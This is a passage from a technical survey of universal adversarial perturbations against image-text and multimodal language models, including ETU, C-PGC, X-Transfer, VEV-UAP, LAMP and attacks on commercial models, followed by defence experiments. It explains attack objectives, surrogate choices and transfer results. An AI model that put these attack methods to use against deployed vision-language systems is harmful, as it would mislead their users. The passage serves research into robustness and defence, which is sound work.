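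Transfer rates depend much more on the dataset used for testing than on the one used to compute the perturbation. In caption retrieval, they are about 22 points higher on MSCOCO than on Flickr30K, whichever dataset the perturbation came from. MSCOCO is harder for these models even without an attack, so the correct caption probably outscores the others by a smaller margin and is easier to displace.

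This is a mild test of universality, because both collections contain captioned everyday photographs. C-PGC also replaces a word in every caption, and a word that disrupts one set of captions will probably disrupt the other.

### Grounding, captioning and entailment

The published visual grounding results for ETU and C-PGC look very different. Both groups attacked ALBEF on RefCOCO+, a collection of photographs with short phrases that each refer to one object, but Zhang, Huang and Bai tested ETU on a harder task than Fang's group used for C-PGC.

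| | ETU | C-PGC |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | TCL |
| Images used to compute the perturbation | Flickr30K | RefCOCO+ training images |
| Change to the text | none | one word |
| ALBEF's accuracy before the attack | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| ALBEF's accuracy after the attack | 48.5% | 42.2% |

ETU removed 5% of ALBEF's original accuracy and C-PGC removed 28%. The surrogate could explain much of this difference, since C-PGC used TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF, and ETU used CLIP, which doesn't. C-PGC also replaces a word in the text, and this could explain much of the difference too. A grounding phrase may have only a few words, and a person might also pick the wrong object if the most important word were missing. C-PGC's perturbation came from the same collection as the test images, so its result shows transfer to another model but not to another collection.

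A perturbation's success in retrieval does not reliably predict its success in grounding. In caption retrieval on Flickr30K, C-PGC perturbations made with TCL broke 50% of ALBEF's correct matches, while those made with X-VLM broke only 24%. But in grounding, the X-VLM perturbation lowered ALBEF's accuracy more, to 37.6%, compared with 42.2% for the TCL one and 37.1% for one made with ALBEF itself. X-VLM may be a better surrogate for locating objects because its training aligns phrases with parts of an image.

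Captioning gives a cleaner comparison because the attack changes only the image. ETU, computed on CLIP, lowered BLIP's CIDEr score on MSCOCO from 131.4 to 114.8, a loss of 13%. C-PGC, computed on TCL, lowered it from 133.3 to 88.9, a loss of 33%. C-PGC's image pattern therefore did more damage without the replaced word, although the two attacks used different surrogates. Even when Fang's group computed the perturbation on BLIP itself, the score fell only to 62.5, so the captions kept some overlap with human-written ones. One would expect a smaller loss in captioning than in retrieval, because a partly correct caption still raises the CIDEr score, while retrieval is scored only on whether the top result is correct.

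The entailment results are the weakest of the three. C-PGC used perturbations made from the task's own training images and lowered the accuracy of ALBEF and TCL by nearly 20% on average. Fang and colleagues warn that many of the test labels are wrong and present the results for reference only. As in retrieval, replacing a word may also change the correct answer.

### Computing one perturbation on many encoders

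An attacker who doesn't know the target can compute the perturbation on several surrogates, so that it depends less on the quirks of any one of them. This becomes expensive as the number of surrogates grows. Huang and colleagues reduced the cost in X-Transfer by using only a few encoders at each step, drawn from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 versions of CLIP. Like UniA, the search needs no captions. It lowers the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed image. Each step does the following:

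1. Give every encoder i in the pool the score Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ). Here Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity that remains under the attack, nᵢ is the number of times the search has used encoder i, and n is the total over all encoders.
2. Select the encoders with the highest scores (4 from the pool of 16, 8 from 32 or 16 from 64).
3. Move the perturbation by one sign step that lowers the average similarity on these encoders, and clip it to the budget of 12/255.
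4. Update the running averages and counts.

The first part of the score is higher for encoders that the perturbation hasn't yet fooled, and the second is higher for encoders that the search has rarely used. Suppose n is 100. An encoder with a remaining similarity of 0.9 and 50 uses scores 0.9 + 0.43 = 1.33. Another, with a similarity of 0.3 and 5 uses, scores 0.3 + 1.36 = 1.66, so the search checks it first. If its similarity and n stayed the same, its score would be about 0.91 once it had been used 25 times, and the search would choose the encoder that is harder to fool.

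Huang and colleagues computed the patterns on ImageNet images and tested them on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool. The success rate is the share of the original score that the model loses, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% gives a success rate of 75%. The classification column averages results on eight image datasets, including traffic signs, food and cars, which CLIP classified from the label names. The retrieval results are for MSCOCO. For each earlier method, the table shows the version with the highest classification average.

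| Method | Surrogate | Classification | Caption retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | image classifier | 40.7% | 33.7% | 24.3% |
| TRM-UAP | GoogLeNet | 42.0% | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| Meta-UAP | several classifiers | 50.8% | 42.5% | 34.1% |
| ETU | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 49.8% | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| C-PGC | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 51.6% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| X-Transfer | 1 encoder | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
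| X-Transfer | pool of 16 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| X-Transfer | pool of 32 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| X-Transfer | pool of 64 | 75.6% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

Increasing the pool from one encoder to 16 raised the classification average by 21 points. The next 16 encoders added 4 points, and the last 32 added 2.

An ablation by Huang's group suggests that X-Transfer's success depends more on the variety of encoders than on the rule for choosing them, though the group gives the rule most of the credit. Going from one encoder to random choice among 16 added 18.5 points, for a result of 66.9%, and the scoring rule added only 2.3 more. Selection does save computing time, since using one selected encoder per step took 0.3 GPU days and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8.

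The same pattern works on very different images, but not equally well. With the pool of 64, the loss was 98% on CIFAR-100, 89% on traffic signs and 63% on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are tiny and have to be enlarged, so they contain little detail to offset a strong pattern. The main comparison doesn't include random noise, so it doesn't show how much of the loss on such images any disturbance of that size would cause. Huang and colleagues also report that it matters little which images are used to compute the pattern, which agrees with the results of swapping Flickr30K and MSCOCO.

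### Classifier patterns on CLIP

The first three rows of the X-Transfer comparison are directly relevant to the claim that methods built for classifiers fall short on image-text models. Huang's group took existing patterns, computed on ordinary image models without any text, and added them to images for CLIP, rather than using those methods to compute new patterns on CLIP. Meta-UAP did about as well as ETU and C-PGC, even though the latter two use captions and were computed on a CLIP model. Their surrogate, the ViT-B/16 encoder, also appears to be one of the nine targets, which would slightly favour ETU and C-PGC.

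The classifier patterns also lowered retrieval scores. Meta-UAP removed 31% of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, 42% of its caption retrieval score and 34% of its image retrieval score. If patterns from classifiers missed something specific to matching images with text, one would expect retrieval scores to fall by a smaller share than classification accuracy, but they fell by a larger one. This counts against the claim, although it isn't a controlled test because the photographs and the difficulty of the tasks differ.

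C-PGC's lead over ETU is also smaller in this comparison. Huang and colleagues apply each perturbation to images, apparently without C-PGC's replaced word, and C-PGC leads by only about 3 to 4 points in retrieval. In Fang's experiments with the same surrogate, C-PGC also changed the text, and its average transfer lead on MSCOCO was 11 points in caption retrieval and 19 in image retrieval. Replacing a word probably produced much of the lead in Fang's experiments, although the two groups tested different targets.

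The surrogate's architecture mattered more than whether it had learned from text. C-PGC and ETU patterns computed on CLIP's ResNets lowered classification accuracy by 24% to 25%, about half as much as those computed on ViT-B/16. TRM-UAP patterns computed on GoogLeNet also lowered it more, perhaps because TRM-UAP targets early layers. X-Transfer's search selected mostly vision transformers, which were harder to fool.

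X-Transfer's patterns look to people like buildings mixed with fragments of text, although the objective only pushes embeddings away from their original values. CLIP encoders associate the patterns with unrelated things such as cheese. Patterns generated with encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures resemble such pictures. This supports the view that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, but what a person recognises in the pattern may have little to do with what the network detects.

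### Large models that generate text

Many newer models pass the output of an image encoder to a large language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. Huang and colleagues tested their patterns on four such models, none of which they had used in the search. The table gives the percentage of the original score lost in captioning on MSCOCO and in question answering on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. "Best earlier method" is the highest result among the published methods they compared.

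| Model | Captioning, best earlier method | Captioning, X-Transfer (64) | Questions, best earlier method | Questions, X-Transfer (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 22.9% | 53.3% | 13.4% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 17.2% | 29.6% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| BLIP2 | 13.0% | 64.1% | 17.2% | 53.7% |

X-Transfer more than doubled the best earlier result in most of these tests, but LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 kept about 70% of their captioning score. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0%, which is less than it lost under several earlier methods. All four models use an image encoder from the CLIP family, so the experiment tests transfer to new language models and tasks more than to new kinds of image encoder.

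With access to the target's own image encoder, an attacker can do much more damage. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, attack the encoder's attention layers. In these layers, the queries, keys and values all come from image patches. The method, first called Doubly-UAP and now VEV-UAP, maximises the average of

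1 − cos( Vₗ(x + v), Vₗ(x) )

over the training images and a few middle layers, where Vₗ(x) is the set of value vectors in layer l for image x. It uses neither text nor the language model. The group computed each pattern from 200,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, a third larger than X-Transfer's.

To measure success, they asked each model to name the main object in 5,000 images. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the model's answers for the clean and perturbed images, measured with CLIP's text encoder, fell below 0.9. They also measured accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. The second attack in the table pushes the encoder's output embedding away from its clean position, as UniA does.

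| Model | No perturbation | Output embedding | Value vectors | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | VQAv2 accuracy, value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4% | 26.9% | 96.1% | 80.0% | 0.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5% | 23.3% | 94.1% | 75.6% | 46.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 89.9% | excluded | excluded |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4% | 78.8% | 96.4% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

These models can give different answers to the same image, so the column without a perturbation serves as a baseline. MiniGPT-4's answer changed enough to count as a success in 42.5% of cases with nothing added to the image, so the 89.9% success rate with the perturbation overstates its effect. The group left MiniGPT-4 out of the VQAv2 test because it answered only 24.2% of the questions correctly without a perturbation.

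The perturbations had high success rates against object naming, but their effect on question answering differed greatly between models. LLaVA-1.5 often produced repetitive or meaningless text and got almost every question wrong, while InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL kept more than half of their accuracy.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the encoder is most vulnerable at the value vectors in its middle layers. The evidence is strong for LLaVA-1.5, where attacking these vectors succeeded in 93.6% of cases, while attacking the value vectors in all layers succeeded in only 21.8%. On InstructBLIP, however, attacking the middle layers' queries (92.3%) or keys (91.5%) worked almost as well as attacking their values (93.7%). On Qwen2.5-VL, attacking the values in all layers still succeeded in 88.9% of cases.

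One pattern computed on the EVA-CLIP encoder worked on both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which have different language models. A pattern computed on one version of CLIP worked on both LLaVA-1.5 and an earlier LLaVA. The perturbations therefore work across images, questions and language models, as long as the image encoder stays the same. Such transfer is easier than ordinary black-box transfer because the attacker computes the pattern on the target's own image encoder.

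### Several images at once

*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take several images in one query. In its example, an attacker places adverts on a web page but doesn't control the other pictures, their number or their order. LAMP computes two patterns with a budget of 12/255 and adds them to two of the images. The surrogate is Mantis-CLIP, an open model made for such queries.

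LAMP's loss has five parts. The first is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct next token. It has the same form as the fooling loss that NAG used on ImageNet labels. Generating text is also a sequence of classifications, since a language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. Two parts push the model's hidden states and attention patterns away from those for clean images. A "contagious" part makes tokens from the clean images and the text pay more attention to the perturbed images. The last part weakens the link between an image and its number in the query, so that the attack depends less on the image's position.

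Ishmam's group tested the patterns on seven open models and five sets of questions. LAMP's average success rate was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attack in each case. LAMP averaged 71.9% on the surrogate and 79.4% on a Qwen-2.5 model that the group hadn't used to compute the patterns.

Perturbations rarely work better on an unfamiliar model than on their own surrogate. The scoring method may explain this result, because it counts every wrong answer as a success, including those the model would have given without the attack. The main results don't include error rates on clean images. If a model answers 45% of questions wrongly without an attack and 73% with one, the attack has broken at least 28 of the 55 correct answers in every hundred, or 51%, which is a serious effect but much smaller than a 73% success rate.

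The results for the earlier methods also suggest a high error rate without an attack. On Mantis-CLIP, six quite different attacks all scored between 52% and 58% on Mantis-Eval, one of the five question sets. X-Transfer was only one point ahead of C-PGC there, although it was far stronger in Huang's experiments. Two of the six attacks have identical figures on all five sets, which looks like a copying error. Mantis-Eval has only 217 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

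LAMP beats the best of these six attacks by 16 points, a lead too large to dismiss as chance. It is less clear how much the contagious part contributes. In the main ablation, removing it lowers success on Mantis-Eval from 73.4% to 70.3%, but an appendix gives 61.1% for what seems to be the same comparison. Adding a second perturbed image clearly helped, but adding more made little difference.

### Commercial models

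X-Transfer, VEV-UAP and LAMP report results only for models with public weights. The VEV-UAP experiments use GPT-4o, but only to rate how much the answers changed.

Some evidence suggests that universal perturbations can also affect commercial models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a targeted attack in which one perturbation is meant to make any image resemble a chosen target. Attacks on single images often compare random crops of the image with crops of the target. When one perturbation must work for all images, this comparison gives a noisy signal, and there are fewer details of any particular image to match with the target. The method averages over several views of the target and starts from a perturbation learned across many targets. On images not used in the search, its success rate was higher than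 that of the strongest universal method tested, by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0 (apparently percentage points).

*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) uses images designed to maximise the model's uncertainty about the next token. In screenshots, GPT-5 describes one such image as a detailed map of central Europe, while in another example Gemini correctly recognises the image as noise. These are complete adversarial images, not one small pattern added to many photographs, so they don't show that a universal perturbation would work on GPT-5. None of these results come from a commercial model released in 2026, so we don't know how well a universal perturbation would work on current commercial models.

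## Defence experiments

A defender can compute a universal perturbation as easily as an attacker can, and then train a network to ignore or remove it. The main options are to retrain the model, to detect and repair perturbed images, or to clean every image before the model receives it. In a fair test, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, but many published tests don't meet this condition.

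### Universal adversarial training

Fine-tuning VGG-F on a fixed set of ten perturbations had helped only a little. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep updating the perturbation while the network trains. They look for weights w that solve

min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ + v) ]

where ℓ is the training loss and N the number of images. The inner part looks for the one perturbation v that raises the average loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Per-image adversarial training puts the maximum inside the sum, so every image gets its own worst perturbation.

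Training against a shared perturbation takes less computation than training against a separate one for each image. In per-image training with seven attack steps, each batch takes seven gradient computations to find the perturbations and an eighth to update the weights. Those perturbations are no use for the next batch, which contains other images. A shared perturbation still works on the next batch, so Shafahi and colleagues can improve it by one step per batch and carry it over, which takes two gradient computations per batch. A faster version gets both gradients from the same backward pass, so it takes about as long as ordinary training.

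The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8. For the last column, they computed a new universal perturbation on each trained network.

| Training | Gradient computations per batch | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, new universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image, one step | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-image, seven steps | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% |
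| Universal | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under a new perturbation from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. A ResNet-101 reached 74.4% under attack, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training, though the group doesn't report its accuracy on clean images.

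These are good results against an attacker who knows of the defence and uses batch gradient ascent or Algorithm 1. Stronger methods such as SGA and DM-UAP came later, and a hardened network might do worse against them. An attacker who can compute a separate perturbation for each image can also fool the network more easily. Under a per-image attack with 20 steps, the universally trained CIFAR-10 network classified only 17.2% of images correctly.

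### The Perturbation Rectifying Network

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it. This Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN) takes an image and outputs a repaired copy. The group trains only the PRN, so that the classifier gives the repaired copy the same label as the clean image. Half the training images carry a perturbation from a set of 250. The group computed 20 of these with Algorithm 1 and made the rest by combining those 20 at random.

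A detector then decides whether to use the repaired copy:

1. Subtract the repaired copy from the incoming image.
2. Turn the difference into a greyscale pattern and measure how strongly each spatial frequency occurs in it.
3. Let a simple classifier judge from these frequencies whether the image contained a perturbation.
4. If so, pass the repaired copy to the main classifier. Otherwise, pass on the original image.

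On GoogLeNet, with the l-infinity budget of 10, the defended system kept 96.4% of the network's clean accuracy on a test set in which half the images were unperturbed. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2020) used the same measure and found that GoogLeNet kept 69.1% with no defence. If accuracy on the unperturbed images did not fall, the defence raised accuracy on the perturbed images from about 38% to 93% of the clean accuracy, which is a large recovery.

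The test perturbations came from the same algorithm as the training ones, and the PRN is less effective against perturbations from other algorithms. Mopuri and colleagues found that it cut the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 78.5% to 21.4% for Algorithm 1, but from 83.5% to 52.5% for GD-UAP with training images. The PRN is also less effective at larger budgets. When Borkar and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 15 on CaffeNet, the share of clean accuracy that the network kept with the PRN fell from 93.6% to 60.3%, compared with 54.3% without any defence.

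Neither experiment gave the attacker access to the PRN. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a stronger attack is possible if the attacker knows the PRN, since gradients pass through it to the image. Borkar and colleagues ran such an attack on CaffeNet, and it changed 87% of labels, about as many as on the undefended network.

Akhtar and colleagues expect their detector to catch these stronger perturbations. Borkar's attack apparently didn't include the detector, so this remains untested. But the detector only chooses between the original image and the repaired copy, so an attacker could search for a pattern that changes the label of both, making the detector's choice irrelevant.

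### Repairing features inside the network

Borkar and colleagues repair the damage inside the classifier. A convolutional filter outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so if no pixel value changes by more than 10, the output of a first-layer filter changes by at most 10 times the sum of its absolute weights. Filters with large weights can therefore pass on the most noise. When the group removed the noise from the outputs of the more vulnerable half of GoogLeNet's first-layer filters, accuracy on 1,000 perturbed images rose from 25% to 68%, close to the 70% for clean images. This supports the view that universal perturbations do much of their damage in the early layers.

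A real defender doesn't know the noise, so can't subtract it. The group therefore trained small networks to restore the outputs of these filters in up to six layers, first on ordinary universal perturbations and then on new ones computed against the defence. An attacker with full access, using Algorithm 1 on CaffeNet, changed 18% of labels after one pass over the data and 42% after 300, with no further gain up to 600. That is about half the rate against the PRN, but the PRN wasn't given extra training on attacks against itself, so the comparison is biased towards feature repair.

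With its features repaired, ResNet-152 was 73.1% accurate under a gradient attack on the defended network, compared with 79% on clean images. Shared adversarial training, which is related to universal adversarial training but recomputes the perturbation in several steps for each weight update, reached 72.7% in the paper that introduced it. Repairing features and retraining the whole network therefore seem about equally effective on ResNet-152.

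### Smoothing and JPEG compression

Input cleaning needs no knowledge of the attack. Smoothing replaces each pixel value with an average or median of its neighbours' values. If a perturbation shifts three neighbouring values by +10, −10 and +10, their average shifts by only about 3.3. Bilateral smoothing gives more weight to neighbours of similar colour, so it preserves edges better. JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes much of the fine detail.

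Mopuri and colleagues tried these treatments on GoogLeNet. The table also shows what each does to clean images.

| Treatment | Accuracy, clean images | Fooling rate, Algorithm 1 | Fooling rate, GD-UAP with training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.1% | 32.8% | 32.7% |
| Median smoothing | 51.8% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
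| JPEG, quality 75% | 67.5% | 42.6% | 61.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50% | 64.2% | 31.4% | 44.6% |
| PRN | 68.9% | 21.4% | 52.5% |

Bilateral smoothing is the most consistent of these defences, but it lowers clean accuracy by nine points. JPEG compression lowers it less, but also removes less of the perturbation's effect, and on some networks it doesn't help. Mopuri and colleagues report exactly the same fooling rate for ResNet-152 with and without JPEG. Borkar and colleagues also found no benefit on that network, which makes a copying error less likely. On CaffeNet, they found that JPEG made the results slightly worse.

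All these perturbations came from searches on the undefended network. An attacker who knows of the smoothing can include it in the search. For a fixed averaging filter H,

H(x + v) = Hx + Hv

so a pattern v works if its smoothed version Hv works. The attacker loses patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel but keeps those that vary slowly. If three neighbouring values all shift by +10, so does their average. How much this restriction weakens an attack is an open question, since Mopuri and colleagues didn't recompute the perturbations with smoothing in place. Median and JPEG rounding are harder to differentiate, but an attacker can approximate their gradients. Shafahi and colleagues point out that in tests with per-image perturbations, attackers who knew of such cleaning steps got past them easily.

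### Input cleaning on image-text models

Fang and colleagues tested C-PGC, which adds a pattern to the image and replaces one word of the caption, against seven treatments. Two of these need explaining:

- Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic images, then removes the noise in many small steps. More noise hides the perturbation better, but it also erases more of the photograph.
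- NRP is a network that its inventors trained to remove perturbations. One version of the test adds LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to correct the caption.

The table gives success rates for caption retrieval on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| Treatment | ALBEF | TCL | X-VLM | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ResNet-101 | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 62.1% | 20.5% | 43.1% | 54.4% | 44.8% |
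| Average smoothing | 29.1% | 29.6% | 17.9% | 43.0% | 49.7% | 27.6% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 37.9% | 32.4% | 19.3% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Median smoothing | 53.1% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 46.3% | 57.9% | 33.8% |
| JPEG | 59.3% | 42.3% | 21.7% | 41.3% | 53.5% | 37.0% |
| NRP | 32.3% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 48.4% | 59.7% | 30.3% |
| NRP and LanguageTool | 29.1% | 21.3% | 15.6% | 47.2% | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Diffusion purification | 64.3% | 65.2% | 66.1% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 70.5% |

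Average smoothing removes two thirds of the attack's success on ALBEF but almost none on the two CLIP models. A likely reason is that the attack also replaces a word in the text, which no treatment of the image can undo. In C-PGC's ablations, the replaced word appeared to account for much of the attack's success on CLIP.

The grammar checker LanguageTool changes the rates by about three points at most. This isn't surprising, since a word such as "luckily" is correctly spelled and the tool has no access to the photograph.

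Diffusion purification raises the attack's success rate on every model except ALBEF. On X-VLM, the rate rises from 20.5% to 66.1%. Purification is unlikely to have made the perturbation that much stronger, so the purifier itself probably damages retrieval. Without a defence, the success rates on ALBEF, TCL and X-VLM range from 21% to 90%, but after purification all three lie between 64% and 66%, as would be expected if the purifier caused most of the failures.

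Fang and colleagues also suspect that purification removes texture or meaning that these models need. They still list the results as attack success rates, and they report no run with clean images. The missing control would be to purify the unperturbed photographs, leave the captions unchanged, and count how many originally correct matches break. If this broke 60 of 100 matches on X-VLM, the attack would account for only about 6 of the 66 failures. A better success rate would be the share of matches surviving purification that the attack breaks, which here would be 6 of 40, or 15%. Testing purified clean photographs with the replaced word would separate the effect of the word from that of the pattern.

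Smoothing needs the same control, because it lowered GoogLeNet's clean accuracy so much. Some of the 29.1% on ALBEF may come from the blurred photographs and the replaced word rather than the pattern. If so, smoothing removes more of the pattern's effect than the table suggests. But Fang's group reports no run in which the attacker recomputed the pattern with a defence in place, so the figures apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

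### Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders

Researchers have also retrained CLIP's image encoder, mostly on per-image perturbations. TeCoA, from Mao and colleagues, perturbs ImageNet photographs and trains the encoder to keep each photograph's embedding closest to the text embedding of its correct label name. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version used a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and two attack steps per image, and ten steps with a different optimiser work better.

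FARE, the method of *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels. It looks for encoder weights w that solve

min over w of the average over x of [ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_w(x + r) − f_CLIP(x)‖² ]

where f_CLIP is the original encoder and r a perturbation made for image x. The new encoder should thus give a perturbed photograph nearly the same embedding as the old encoder gave the clean one. Because the embeddings stay close to the originals, other systems built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

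How much clean accuracy a defence loses depends on the method and the data. In *Robust CLIP*'s zero-shot tests, TeCoA did best on ImageNet, which it had been trained on with labels. On 13 other datasets, the original CLIP had the highest clean accuracy, TeCoA lost a significant amount, and FARE lost much less. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also describes TeCoA as generalising poorly beyond its fine-tuning data and harming large models that use its encoder to generate text. Under per-image attacks, the original CLIP failed completely.

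The attacks in those zero-shot tests were not universal, but Huang and colleagues tried their universal X-Transfer patterns on TeCoA and FARE encoders. The encoders largely resisted the l-infinity patterns, while l2 patterns and patches remained more effective. The budgets were not equal, because the search penalises the size of l2 patterns and patches but sets no fixed limit. The results still show that training against one kind of perturbation doesn't protect well against others. The patterns apparently came from ordinary CLIP encoders, so this was a transfer test. An attacker who knows of the defence would compute the pattern on the fine-tuned encoder.

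As Shafahi and colleagues note, a model that resists every per-image perturbation within a budget also resists every universal one within it, since a per-image attacker could have chosen the universal pattern. That argument doesn't cover the usual universal attacks on CLIP, because their budget is 12/255, while the strongest versions in *Robust CLIP* were trained with 4/255. A robust image encoder also doesn't help against a replaced word. *Robustness in Both Domains* proposes LEAF, a method for making the text encoder robust as well, which would be worth testing against C-PGC's universal word.

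### Certified guarantees

None of these defences comes with a proof that stronger attacks will fail. Randomised smoothing, a general method for certifying classifiers, does provide one. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and outputs the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

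can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. By the argument above, the guarantee covers universal perturbations too.

Universal perturbations are difficult to certify against because they are large. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the l2 budget of 2,000 is about 7.8. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p, the probability of that label under noise, is at least 0.99993. This gives a certified radius R of 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying the full budget would therefore require a σ of about 2, twice the range of pixel values, and hardly any photograph would remain recognisable.

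A guarantee designed for universal perturbations could be less demanding than a per-image one, because the same pattern has to work on all images. Suppose one image changes label when a certain pixel value rises by 1, and another when the same value falls by 1. With a perturbation budget of 1.5, neither image can get a per-image certificate. But no single pattern changes both labels, so a universal perturbation has a fooling rate of at most 50% on the pair. Proving such a bound for a real network would require analysing many images jointly, which takes far more computation than checking them one at a time.
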